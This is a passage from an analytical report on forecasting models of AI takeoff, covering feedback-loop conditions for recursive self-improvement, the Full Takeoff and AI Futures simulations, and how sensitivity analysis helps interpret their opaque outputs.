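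If there is a shortest possible trip, Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI does more of the work, trips get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once trips can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off at some ceiling. He points out that this ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence, for example because of the kind of chip or algorithm in use or a lack of training data.

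A made-up example shows how much a minimum trip time matters. Suppose each trip raises A by 20%, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many trips then fit into ten years, so growth is singular. After 24 trips and a little over nine years, a trip takes about a month. If trips can't get shorter than a month, there is no singularity, and A grows about ninefold a year from then on. For the first nine years, growth is identical with or without the minimum, which is one reason Ord says that local measurements cannot show which outcome will follow.

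*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different route. It divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. When an improvement takes time to return in a successor system, its effects can multiply by at most this ratio during each delay, however fast the research is. With a ratio of 2 and a delay of a year, they can at most double each year. Adding researchers or compute can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress isn't evidence that the process is feeding itself.

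Burtsev's agreement with Ord shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details of Ord's model. It isn't independent evidence about AI, because both put a delay into their equations and worked out what follows.

Small models work best for this sort of argument. Ord changed one assumption, that improvements feed back instantly, and a singularity went from the expected result of rapid growth to a rather demanding special case. Anyone can find that assumption, follow the proof and decide whether the assumption is true of real laboratories. In the previous section's terms, they can say why the output arises and what would happen if generation times were different. Someone has to look at laboratories to find out whether generation times have a minimum and how long it is, and Ord suggests requiring the leading ones to report their current generation times.

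### Following the loop one link at a time

The equation L = K × A also leaves out a step. The A in this section's starting equation is about training, and a laboratory that can train a system with less compute doesn't automatically get more research out of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds capability, C, between algorithms and research. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems contribute more to research, and the research improves the algorithms.

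They describe each link by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.3% more research effort, then 1% more efficiency gives 0.6% more research effort. To complete the loop, we multiply by the return to research. Progress in algorithms is self-sustaining, meaning that it speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, if:

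return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

Because the strengths of the links multiply, one very weak link can stop the acceleration even if the others are strong. Even full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration if the return to research is too low.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the values in the condition. Estimates for language models suggest that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and chips at AI companies have also grown roughly threefold a year. If a threefold increase in research inputs goes with a threefold increase in efficiency, the return to research is 1.

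They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. They define C as the exponential of the index, so each additional point multiplies C by the same factor. The elasticity of C to training compute is then about 6.5, so each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that doubling efficiency adds the same number of points, which would be wrong if new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs.

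The unknown link is how much each extra point increases research effort. With the other two links at 1 and 6.5, the increase must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point, for the loop to sustain itself. At that level, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort, and the doubled effort eventually doubles efficiency again.

To see whether AI has reached this level, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below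 the 15% threshold.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. Multiplying the three numbers gives a strength of about 0.56. Each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain about 0.56 times as large (in logarithms), then one about 0.32 times as large as the original, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. If these numbers stayed constant, algorithms would improve about 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone would make them, but progress would stop accelerating if those inputs stopped growing.

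### How firm the 9% is

Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough and say they have almost no evidence for the middle link. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were correct for engineers' work, it would exaggerate the effect on research, because labour is only one input. They also suspect that the 9% is an average of a rising value, and that the latest points may be worth more than 9% each, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

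The return of 1 is uncertain too. It would be lower if research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. But one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, which includes every stage of building a model, has efficiency growing tenfold a year. That would raise the return to about 2.1.

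The table shows how strong the loop is under two values for each of these uncertain numbers. The twofold productivity figure is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

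Replacing one published estimate with another is enough to push the result above 1, so I wouldn't put much weight on the conclusion that the loop is currently too weak. The calculation is still valuable because it turns a vague argument about whether AI is "taking off" into a question about three quantities. Laboratories could measure the second much better than outsiders can.

Even a loop stronger than 1 might not stay above 1. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute needed for that process by a factor of a hundred, the total still falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, since progress is fast until the other process accounts for most of the compute. They think spurts are likely, because AI is better at research with results that are easy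 to check, such as making a program run faster, than at designing new architectures.

For the same reason, algorithmic progress might accelerate without much effect on everyday life. AI could become extremely good at optimising code while the broader abilities that most jobs require improve more slowly. The condition would still hold, because it depends only on the abilities that feed back into research.

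### Loops between kinds of research

The models so far include only one kind of research. In reality, better software helps people design chips, and better chips help people write software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when progress in each sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues build on this result and credit Davidson, Halperin and colleagues with the general condition.

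The condition applies to the sectors as a group, so it can hold even when no sector could sustain an acceleration alone. Suppose there are two sectors, and 1% more technology in either one raises the rate of improvement by 0.7% in that sector and by 0.4% in the other. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if technology in both rises by 1%, the rate of improvement in both rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With more sectors and unequal effects, people need to calculate the dominant eigenvalue of a table of these elasticities, a single number that measures the strength of the whole network.

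Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI automated all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. Singular growth needs generation times that shrink towards zero, so the date is better read as the time by which the model must have broken down. A minimum generation time seems especially likely outside software, because chip factories take time to build.

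The hardware loops may be more powerful than the software loop, even if they are slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The article draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, but the percentages are judgements.

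### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

In a model where L = K × A, AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. Ord says that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, and that modelling an intelligence explosion remains an important gap. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because laboratories could also work on intelligence.

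Tadepalli worries about an error in the other direction. If labour is just a quantity, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The two positions are compatible because Ord's lower bound makes sense once AI can do research as well as a person, which the models he discusses assume, while Tadepalli is concerned with the period before that.

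There is no agreed measure of intelligence to use in place of A, and people who agreed on how to rank AI systems could still disagree about the scale. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in playing strength, because Elo is a logarithm of strength. The test for a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. The loop strength of Cunningham and colleagues doesn't depend on the scale for capability, because a change of scale that makes one elasticity larger makes the next one smaller.

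Some measures, however, can reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, has a similar problem. A system with an infinite time horizon could perfectly do the kinds of task in the test and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

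Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks to avoid using a general measure of intelligence. In his model, capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself, and more of one can't replace the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks instantly, and no task can substitute for another. The human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining 10% and work at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli allows for some substitution, which raises this limit to more than 350 times. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

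He estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The return for capability is much higher, at 3.45. To get this figure, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, then uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to humans, so a human share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

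This can be consistent with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is weak because greater capability adds too little research effort. They estimate the loop's strength over the last two years, while Tadepalli's condition concerns what happens eventually, as AI takes over more and more of the tasks. AI could contribute too little to sustain an acceleration now and still contribute enough later.

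In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo run, both returns are above 1 in 49% of draws. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the distributions to span the published evidence and the data come from historical AI development. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

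His model also leaves out the compute that laboratories need for training and experiments, which could be a separate bottleneck. It still makes a narrower version of the assumption about weak researchers, because it treats doing a given task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply. That is more plausible for writing a code test than for choosing which idea to pursue for a year. The capability estimate is also based on 96 tasks that METR could time skilled people doing, and nobody has shown that a frontier laboratory's work has the same distribution of task lengths.

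## How a large takeoff simulation computes its forecast

Large simulations use the same kinds of equations as the last section, but they track separately many quantities that a small model combines. For example, they distinguish the computing power used to train models, run experiments and run AI workers, because a chip can't do more than one of these jobs at once. Each distinction requires more parameters. The AI Futures Model has 33, according to METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which offers an alternative with eight.

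### Distance and speed in the Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy introduced the Full Takeoff Model. The model extended "biological anchors", an earlier framework that forecast human-level AI from the amount of compute needed to train it. Davidson added the period before human-level AI, when AI can already do part of the work.

His basic idea is to divide a distance by a speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, and his best guess of ten thousand amounts to four tenfold increases. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, and it depends on three factors:

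effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add up. Davidson estimated that human effort alone would at first raise effective compute about fivefold a year. Part of that growth comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. That share can't keep rising, so growth later falls to about 2.5-fold a year. Over the whole gap, effective compute grows by an average of about half an order of magnitude a year. The gap is four orders of magnitude, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

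The full simulation replaces this average with a cycle that it repeats at every time step. It multiplies the three factors and compares the product with the thresholds at which AI can perform more tasks. If these thresholds were evenly spaced across the gap, each tenfold increase in the product would add another 20% of tasks. The simulation then checks whether there are enough chips to run AI on all the tasks it can perform, because AI can't replace workers without enough copies running. The combined work of people and AI goes into two growth equations like Jones's, one for software and one for hardware, which determine the algorithms and chips available at the next step. AI also raises world output, which pays for larger training runs.

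Davidson reported how the length of takeoff changed as he added these parts. Modeling human investment more carefully, including some bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out, lengthened takeoff from eight years to about 12. Letting AI automate part of the work then shortened it to about five. Automation therefore more than doubled the average speed over the gap, from a third of a tenfold increase a year to 0.8 of one.

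The Monte Carlo median is lower still partly because excluding the impossible combinations of parameters reduces the typical gap from 4 tenfold increases to about 3.3. At 0.8 tenfold increases a year, crossing that gap takes about four years, which is what Davidson found before he allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

Much of the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year comes from simulation runs in which human-level AI turns out to be easy to develop. In these runs, the largest training run is still using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, and the gap is likely to be small. A company could therefore cross most of the gap just by buying or renting more chips, with little need for AI to improve itself. The rest of the chance comes mostly from runs in which AI has already automated a lot of AI research by the time takeoff begins.

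The simulation also measures how long AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of the tasks in software and hardware research. The median is 4.3 years, longer than the 2.9 years for the general economy, even though Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate. If research is easier to automate, AI reaches 20% of its tasks earlier, when people are still doing most of the research and progress is slower. By the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the general economy, it may already be doing most of the research, so the remaining tasks follow quickly.

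The forecast depends on the assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed with 2020 methods is 10^36 operations, while the largest training run he mentions used about 3 × 10^24. The model has no separate input for training data, and it treats progress as continuous, so it can't simulate a sudden breakthrough.

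*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates investment and the costs of adjusting to it, whereas Davidson had to assume how quickly people would increase their investment. Epoch AI describes the core of GATE as an automation feedback loop, in which investment pays for the compute that trains and runs more capable AI. METR points out that neither its own small model nor the AI Futures Model includes this kind of feedback through the wider economy.

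### Dating the Automated Coder

Davidson concentrated on the period before full automation. He guessed that superintelligence would follow full automation in less than a year, because AI would increase software research effort more than tenfold and algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year. The AI Futures Model covers this later period in much more detail. It has three stages, and the first ends with the Automated Coder. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the test for an Automated Coder is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

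The December 2025 version finds that point by extending METR's time-horizon trend. The modeller chooses how long a time horizon an AI needs to count as an Automated Coder. The program calculates how much effective compute AI would need to reach that horizon, then simulates how long effective compute takes to grow to that level.

A simplified version that counts in months shows how the parameters interact. Suppose the horizon is now half an hour and the next doubling takes 5.5 months, the December median of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 125 years of work, although an early user thought even three years was far more than necessary. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the waits are as follows.

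| Horizon required | If every doubling takes 5.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | 6.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 125 years of work | 8.7 years | 4.0 years |

The developers prefer shrinking doublings because they expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. The horizon would then have to become infinite, which never happens if every doubling takes the same time. In the right-hand column, the horizon becomes infinite after 55 months, so the length of horizon the modeller requires hardly affects the date. In the left-hand column, the same choice moves the date by two and a half years.

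In the real model, changing how quickly the doublings shrink has an even larger effect. METR reports that this one parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simplified version has a smaller spread partly because it counts in months, while the real one counts in effective compute. The modellers expect the supply of computing power to grow more slowly after about 2030, so a run that lasts into the 2030s slows down further.

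In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the date. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

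Kokotajlo thought the present uplift could be as low as about 1.04, based on the bottom of the range in a METR study. In the same calculation, the excess would then start at 0.04 and need almost nine doublings, which would take 3.7 years.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. The full model now runs the three methods separately and combines the results using weights the forecasters chose.

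### From faster coding to better algorithms

AI research requires coding, deciding what to try, and chips for experiments. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default, the curve levels off at 105% so that AI eventually reaches 100%. METR considers the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, and the curve in METR's own model never quite reaches 100%.

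The human coders concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do yet. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, automating 90% of them would multiply coding labour by at most ten, as in the last section. The AI Futures Model lets tasks substitute for each other slightly. Under its default setting, if AI does a fraction f of the tasks arbitrarily fast, coding labour grows by a factor of (1 − f)^(−1.5), which is about 32 when f is 90%.

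The next equations turn coding into progress. Every quantity except A is measured relative to today:

experiments = [w × (experiment compute^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (coding labour^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

research effort = research taste × experiments

rate of change of A = research effort × A^(1 − β)

The powers 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. For coding labour, this is called the stepping-on-toes effect, and doubling the labour multiplies its contribution by only 1.4. The weight w sets how much compute matters compared with coding, and the parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. The median of ρ is about −0.155, so a shortage of compute eventually limits the number of experiments, however much coding AI can do. The last equation is Jones's, with research effort in place of the number of researchers.

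The table applies these equations to one moment of a run. The weight w is 0.6, AI has automated 90% of coding, experiment compute and A have each grown tenfold, and AI has improved the company's research taste by 50%. These five values are made up. The powers and ρ are the model's defaults or medians, and β is 0.315, which was Lifland's median.

| Quantity | How to get it | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|
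| Coding labour | 0.1^(−1.5) | 32 times |
| Contribution of coding | 32^0.5 | 5.6 times |
| Contribution of compute | 10^0.65 | 4.5 times |
| Experiments | combine the last two | 4.9 times |
| Research effort | multiply by 1.5 for taste | 7.3 times |
| Percentage growth of A | divide by 10^0.315 | 3.6 times |

A 32-fold increase in coding labour, together with the extra chips and better taste, raises the growth rate of A only 3.6-fold. If experiment compute had stayed the same, growth would be only 1.4 times as fast as today. With ten times the chips but no automation of coding, it would be 1.7 times as fast.

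The program then adds the gain to A, raises the computing supply for the next period, works out how many more tasks AI can now do, and repeats the calculation. The August version also simulates the training of the leading AI model, which adds the kind of delay that Ord described. This change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, which is consistent with his argument.

### Research taste and the final stage

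Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, better taste makes each experiment more valuable. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and in the December version a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had a taste of 3.7. AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the program averages the taste of those who remain. Average taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and faster once people rely on AI for most decisions.

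The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, so that AI can do all the research. The third stage continues past superintelligence until AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The developers define superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional. They usually use "takeoff" to mean the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so their figures aren't comparable with Davidson's.

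By the third stage, coding has mostly stopped being the bottleneck. The developers therefore want to know whether improvements in taste could keep accelerating progress if nothing else changed. Suppose taste grows as effective compute to the power m. If training compute stays fixed, taste is then proportional to A^m. Putting this into the equation for A gives the growth exponent:

p = 1 + m − β

Taste alone can accelerate progress if m is greater than β. This is the test from the last section, with taste in place of extra researchers.

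Lifland's December medians were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. At these values, a tenfold rise in A makes taste 1.8 times as good but progress 2.1 times as hard, so research slows down. Each doubling of the overall speedup from AI takes about 20% longer than the one before.

But companies will keep adding chips. A tenfold rise in training compute also makes taste 1.8 times as good, without using up any ideas. If A and training compute both rise tenfold, taste improves about threefold, which more than offsets the extra difficulty. This is one reason many simulations reach superintelligence quickly even though taste alone isn't enough to accelerate progress in them.

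Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result of the test. In August, Lifland raised his median estimate of how quickly AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and of top researchers' taste relative to the median researcher's from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's values were 3 and about 4, and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, used 2.69 and 4.35. If Lifland's earlier m of 0.248 corresponds to 2.1 and 3.7, scaling it to the new values gives an m of 0.29 for Lifland, 0.36 for Halstead and 0.38 for Kokotajlo. With β still at 0.315, research driven by taste alone would slow down with Lifland's numbers and accelerate with those of the other two.

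### Which numbers rest on data

Both models use some measurements and a lot of judgement. The table lists some of the parameters that matter most.

| Model | Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Yearly progress in software | roughly a doubling | Past progress |
| Full Takeoff Model | Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | ten thousand times | Judgement, with weak evidence from biology and machine learning |
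| Full Takeoff Model | Training compute for human-level AI | 10^36 operations with 2020 methods | Judgement |
| Full Takeoff Model | Ease of automating AI research | somewhat easier than other work | Judgement |
| AI Futures Model | Present doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months | METR's tests, adjusted by judgement |
| AI Futures Model | Horizon of an Automated Coder | 125 years of work | Judgement |
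| AI Futures Model | Present coding uplift | 2 times | Surveys, one METR study and judgement |
| AI Futures Model | Research speed with unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times today's | Judgement |
| AI Futures Model | Speed at which AI taste improves | 2.1, later 2.3 | Progress on other measures, and one early evaluation |

In both models, the best-supported numbers describe the present. Researchers can measure how fast software has improved, or what length of task an AI system completes today, but they can't yet measure how much effective compute lies between two AI systems that don't exist, or what a company would achieve with unlimited coders. A hundredfold range for the last quantity fairly reflects how little anyone knows about it.

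Some of the measurements are also less reliable than they appear. Kokotajlo chose a coding uplift of 2 as a compromise between the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey, the much lower figure in METR's study and a colleague's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. The estimate of how fast taste improves was originally based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Lifland revised it after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, which seems to be the closest to a direct measurement so far.

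These parameters are based on judgement, and they strongly affect the result. The date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, and the time from there to superintelligence depends heavily on how fast research taste improves.

### Where the opacity comes from

Someone who has read this far could work through any single equation in either model. With all the equations and parameter values, a calculator and a free afternoon, she could also work out some of the programs' results without running them.

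She could get Davidson's eight years by dividing four by a half. She could find Kokotajlo's 21 months, and see that the horizon required for an Automated Coder hardly matters if doubling times shrink quickly. She could work out the condition under which taste alone would accelerate progress, and check whether any set of medians meets it.

METR's eight-parameter model gives her even more. With this report's letters, its main equation is:

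rate of change of A = (L ÷ (1 − f))^λ × compute^ζ × A^(1 − β)

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, ζ (zeta) sets the direct returns to compute, and L ÷ (1 − f) represents people concentrating on the remaining tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly effective compute turns into automation. When f is close to 1, L ÷ (1 − f) grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power v, and before that it grows more slowly. With a fixed number of people and chips, the growth exponent p is therefore at most 1 + λv − β. METR's ranges cap λ at 0.35 and v at 0.67, and β is at least 0.3, so p is at most about 0.93. She would know before the first run that this model can't produce a self-sustaining acceleration with any values drawn from those ranges.

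She could not predict some other results, such as Davidson's fall from 12 years to five, without doing the full calculation. She could tell that automation would shorten takeoff, but to find out by how much, she would have to follow software, hardware, spending and output through every time step as the share of automated tasks changed. With enough patience she could do this by hand, but she would only be repeating the computer's calculation, and she still wouldn't know how a different gap would change the answer.

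The AI Futures Model's developers faced a puzzle of this sort when an early user noticed that changing the parameter for shrinking horizon doublings also changed the length of the takeoff after the Automated Coder. The parameter is meant to predict when the Automated Coder arrives, and it seems to have no role after that. Yet superintelligence followed the Automated Coder in 2.7 years when each doubling took 0.9 times as long as the last, and in more than four years when every doubling took the same time.

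One of the developers suspected that the parameter mattered only because it delayed the start of takeoff to a time when computing power was growing more slowly. To check, he delayed the start in other ways. With the doublings shrinking by 1% each time, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. When he instead lengthened the present doubling time to 9.5 months, the dates were December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases, which seemed to confirm his suspicion. He then realised that the parameter could also change the steepness of the curve for automating coding, which would affect takeoff in a different way. He guessed that the growth of computing power mattered more, but said that checking would take more work.

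This case fits Beisbart's definition of opacity almost exactly. The developer had helped to build the program, knew every equation and could run it whenever he liked, but he still had to experiment to find out why it produced a particular output, and he found only part of the answer. A change in one part of the model had affected another part by two routes, and no single equation contains both.

Feedback loops are the first routes to look for, because a change that passes through A comes back at the next step and affects everything that depends on A. Thresholds complicate this further, since an increase in effective compute may have very little effect until AI becomes better than most of the company's researchers, and then have a large one. Someone who has learned how the model behaves below such a threshold may be quite wrong about how it behaves above it.

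Monte Carlo runs add another difficulty because their results describe a whole population of runs. In 38% of the December simulations with Lifland's parameters, taste alone was enough to accelerate progress. This result is fairly easy to follow because whether taste is enough depends on only three parameters: how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median, how fast AI taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find. In 17% of simulations, the acceleration was strong enough for each doubling of the speedup to take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, but the share was 35% among simulations in which AI reached a superhuman level of coding in 2027.

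The developers give two reasons for this. Some parameters speed up progress both before and after coding is automated, and the developers also set up the sampling so that fast improvement in coding tends to come with fast improvement in taste. A reader could have guessed that early runs would tend to be fast, but not that the share would double. Separating the effect of the equations from the effect of this added correlation would require running the simulation again without the correlation.

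A run of the December version took about a second, but trying three values of each of the 33 parameters, in every combination, would take 3^33 runs, or about 5.6 quadrillion. At that speed, the runs would take roughly 180 million years. The same search over METR's eight parameters would take less than two hours at that speed.

Varying only the most influential parameters is a sensible way to learn about the model, and it will often be enough. The model's website has five main sliders for these parameters, and three values of each make only 243 combinations, which take about four minutes to compute. But the influence of one parameter depends on the values of the others. In the horizon table, for example, the required horizon mattered five times as much in one column as in the other. A parameter that seems to have little effect when the other 28 are at their usual values could have a large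 effect when they are not.

Even METR's model, which has only eight parameters, can produce a surprising result. In its runs, the importance of labour relative to compute has little effect on when AI automates 99% of AI research, although METR notes that one might expect a large effect. Automation multiplies the labour while companies keep adding chips, so both inputs grow quickly, and research speeds up whichever one matters more. Most people would accept this explanation once they heard it, but they would probably need the runs to think of it. A model with 33 parameters produces many more surprising results, and fewer of them have such a short explanation.

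METR's simplification changes the forecast less than one might expect. In its median run, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032, and its author concludes that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. But METR's model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so its author regards it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterward. The AI Futures Model needs its extra parameters mainly to simulate the takeoff itself, where there is the least evidence for setting them.

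## How people interpret outputs they cannot trace

A person who can't follow a simulation step by step can still change something in it and see how the output changes. Modellers call this sensitivity analysis when they change the inputs, and ablation when they remove a whole mechanism. They also look for a surrogate, a simpler formula that behaves like the simulation.

### Changing one parameter at a time

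Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives each parameter in the Full Takeoff Model a "conservative" value, which should slow takeoff down, and an "aggressive" one, which should speed it up. He moved each parameter from one value to the other while holding the rest fixed, and ranked them by how much the results changed. The training compute needed for human-level AI came first, followed by the gap in training compute between automating 20% and 100% of tasks, and then the stepping-on-toes effect. The parameter for how much easier AI research is to automate than other work came only fifth. Epoch AI, which wrote the program, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

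A parameter can rank high because the output is sensitive to it, or just because the modeller is very unsure of its value. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, the length of takeoff is the gap divided by the speed, so a 1% change in either one changes the length by about 1%. But he thinks the gap could be anything from one tenfold increase to eight. At a speed of half a tenfold increase a year, that range gives a takeoff of 2 to 16 years. Varying the speed from 0.4 to 0.7 tenfold increases a year, the slowest and fastest rates in his simple calculation, gives only about 6 to 10 years with the gap held fixed. The ranking therefore shows where better evidence would narrow the forecast most, but not which cause matters most in real laboratories.

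Experiments like this can also produce results that are hard to guess but easy to explain. For example, if the compute needed for human-level AI stays fixed, a wider gap between that and the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks makes takeoff slower but brings human-level AI sooner. The less capable AI then needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and has longer to help with the research.

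Changing one parameter at a time works badly when that parameter can't sensibly change alone. In December 2025, Kokotajlo tried the AI Futures Model with a time horizon that doubles at a constant rate. With his other parameters unchanged, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than in his original forecast. But he wasn't sure he should have left them unchanged, because constant doublings would change what he takes a given time horizon to mean, and so perhaps how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match recent progress, the date was 2030. Constant doublings therefore delay the Automated Coder by about five years or about one, depending on what else changes with them.

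### Varying everything at once

Modellers can study one parameter while drawing the others at random, so that the result doesn't rely on a single setting of the others. Thomas Kwa did this for the eight-parameter model he built at METR. For each parameter, he plotted the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research against the parameter's value, while the other seven varied.

Two parameters had a large effect: how quickly ideas get harder to find (β), and how much more effective compute AI needs to automate more of the research. In Kwa's range for the second, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Despite this wide range, the median date doesn't reach 2036 unless the multiplier is above about 37, and setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, only moves the median to 2034.

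After also trying variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa came to think that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. That is a strong conclusion to draw from experiments whose parameter values he describes as educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around. If the range chosen for a parameter is too narrow, the parameter will look unimportant, and the analysis can't reveal the mistake.

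The AI Futures Project has published a basic sensitivity analysis, which an early user summarised in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The date when the Automated Coder arrives depends most on the time horizon, while the time from then to superintelligence depends most on research taste. Someone could therefore become very good at predicting when the Automated Coder arrives while learning almost nothing about takeoff.

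Several other parameters could extend the time to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. One is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour. In their notes, the user attributes this parameter's influence mostly to its enormous range.

Random draws are also harder to interpret when the inputs are correlated. In Davidson's 10,000 simulations, fast growth in spending on software research usually comes with fast growth in spending on hardware research, so runs with fast software spending growth tend to finish early partly because of the hardware spending. Davidson suspects he made the correlations too strong, which would make extreme results more common.

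Davidson also reran the whole set with a different distribution for the compute needed for human-level AI, with a median of 10^31 operations instead of about 10^36. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 6.1. The equations were the same in both sets, so the whole difference comes from the distribution, which Davidson chose by judgement before running the simulations.

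### Switching a mechanism off

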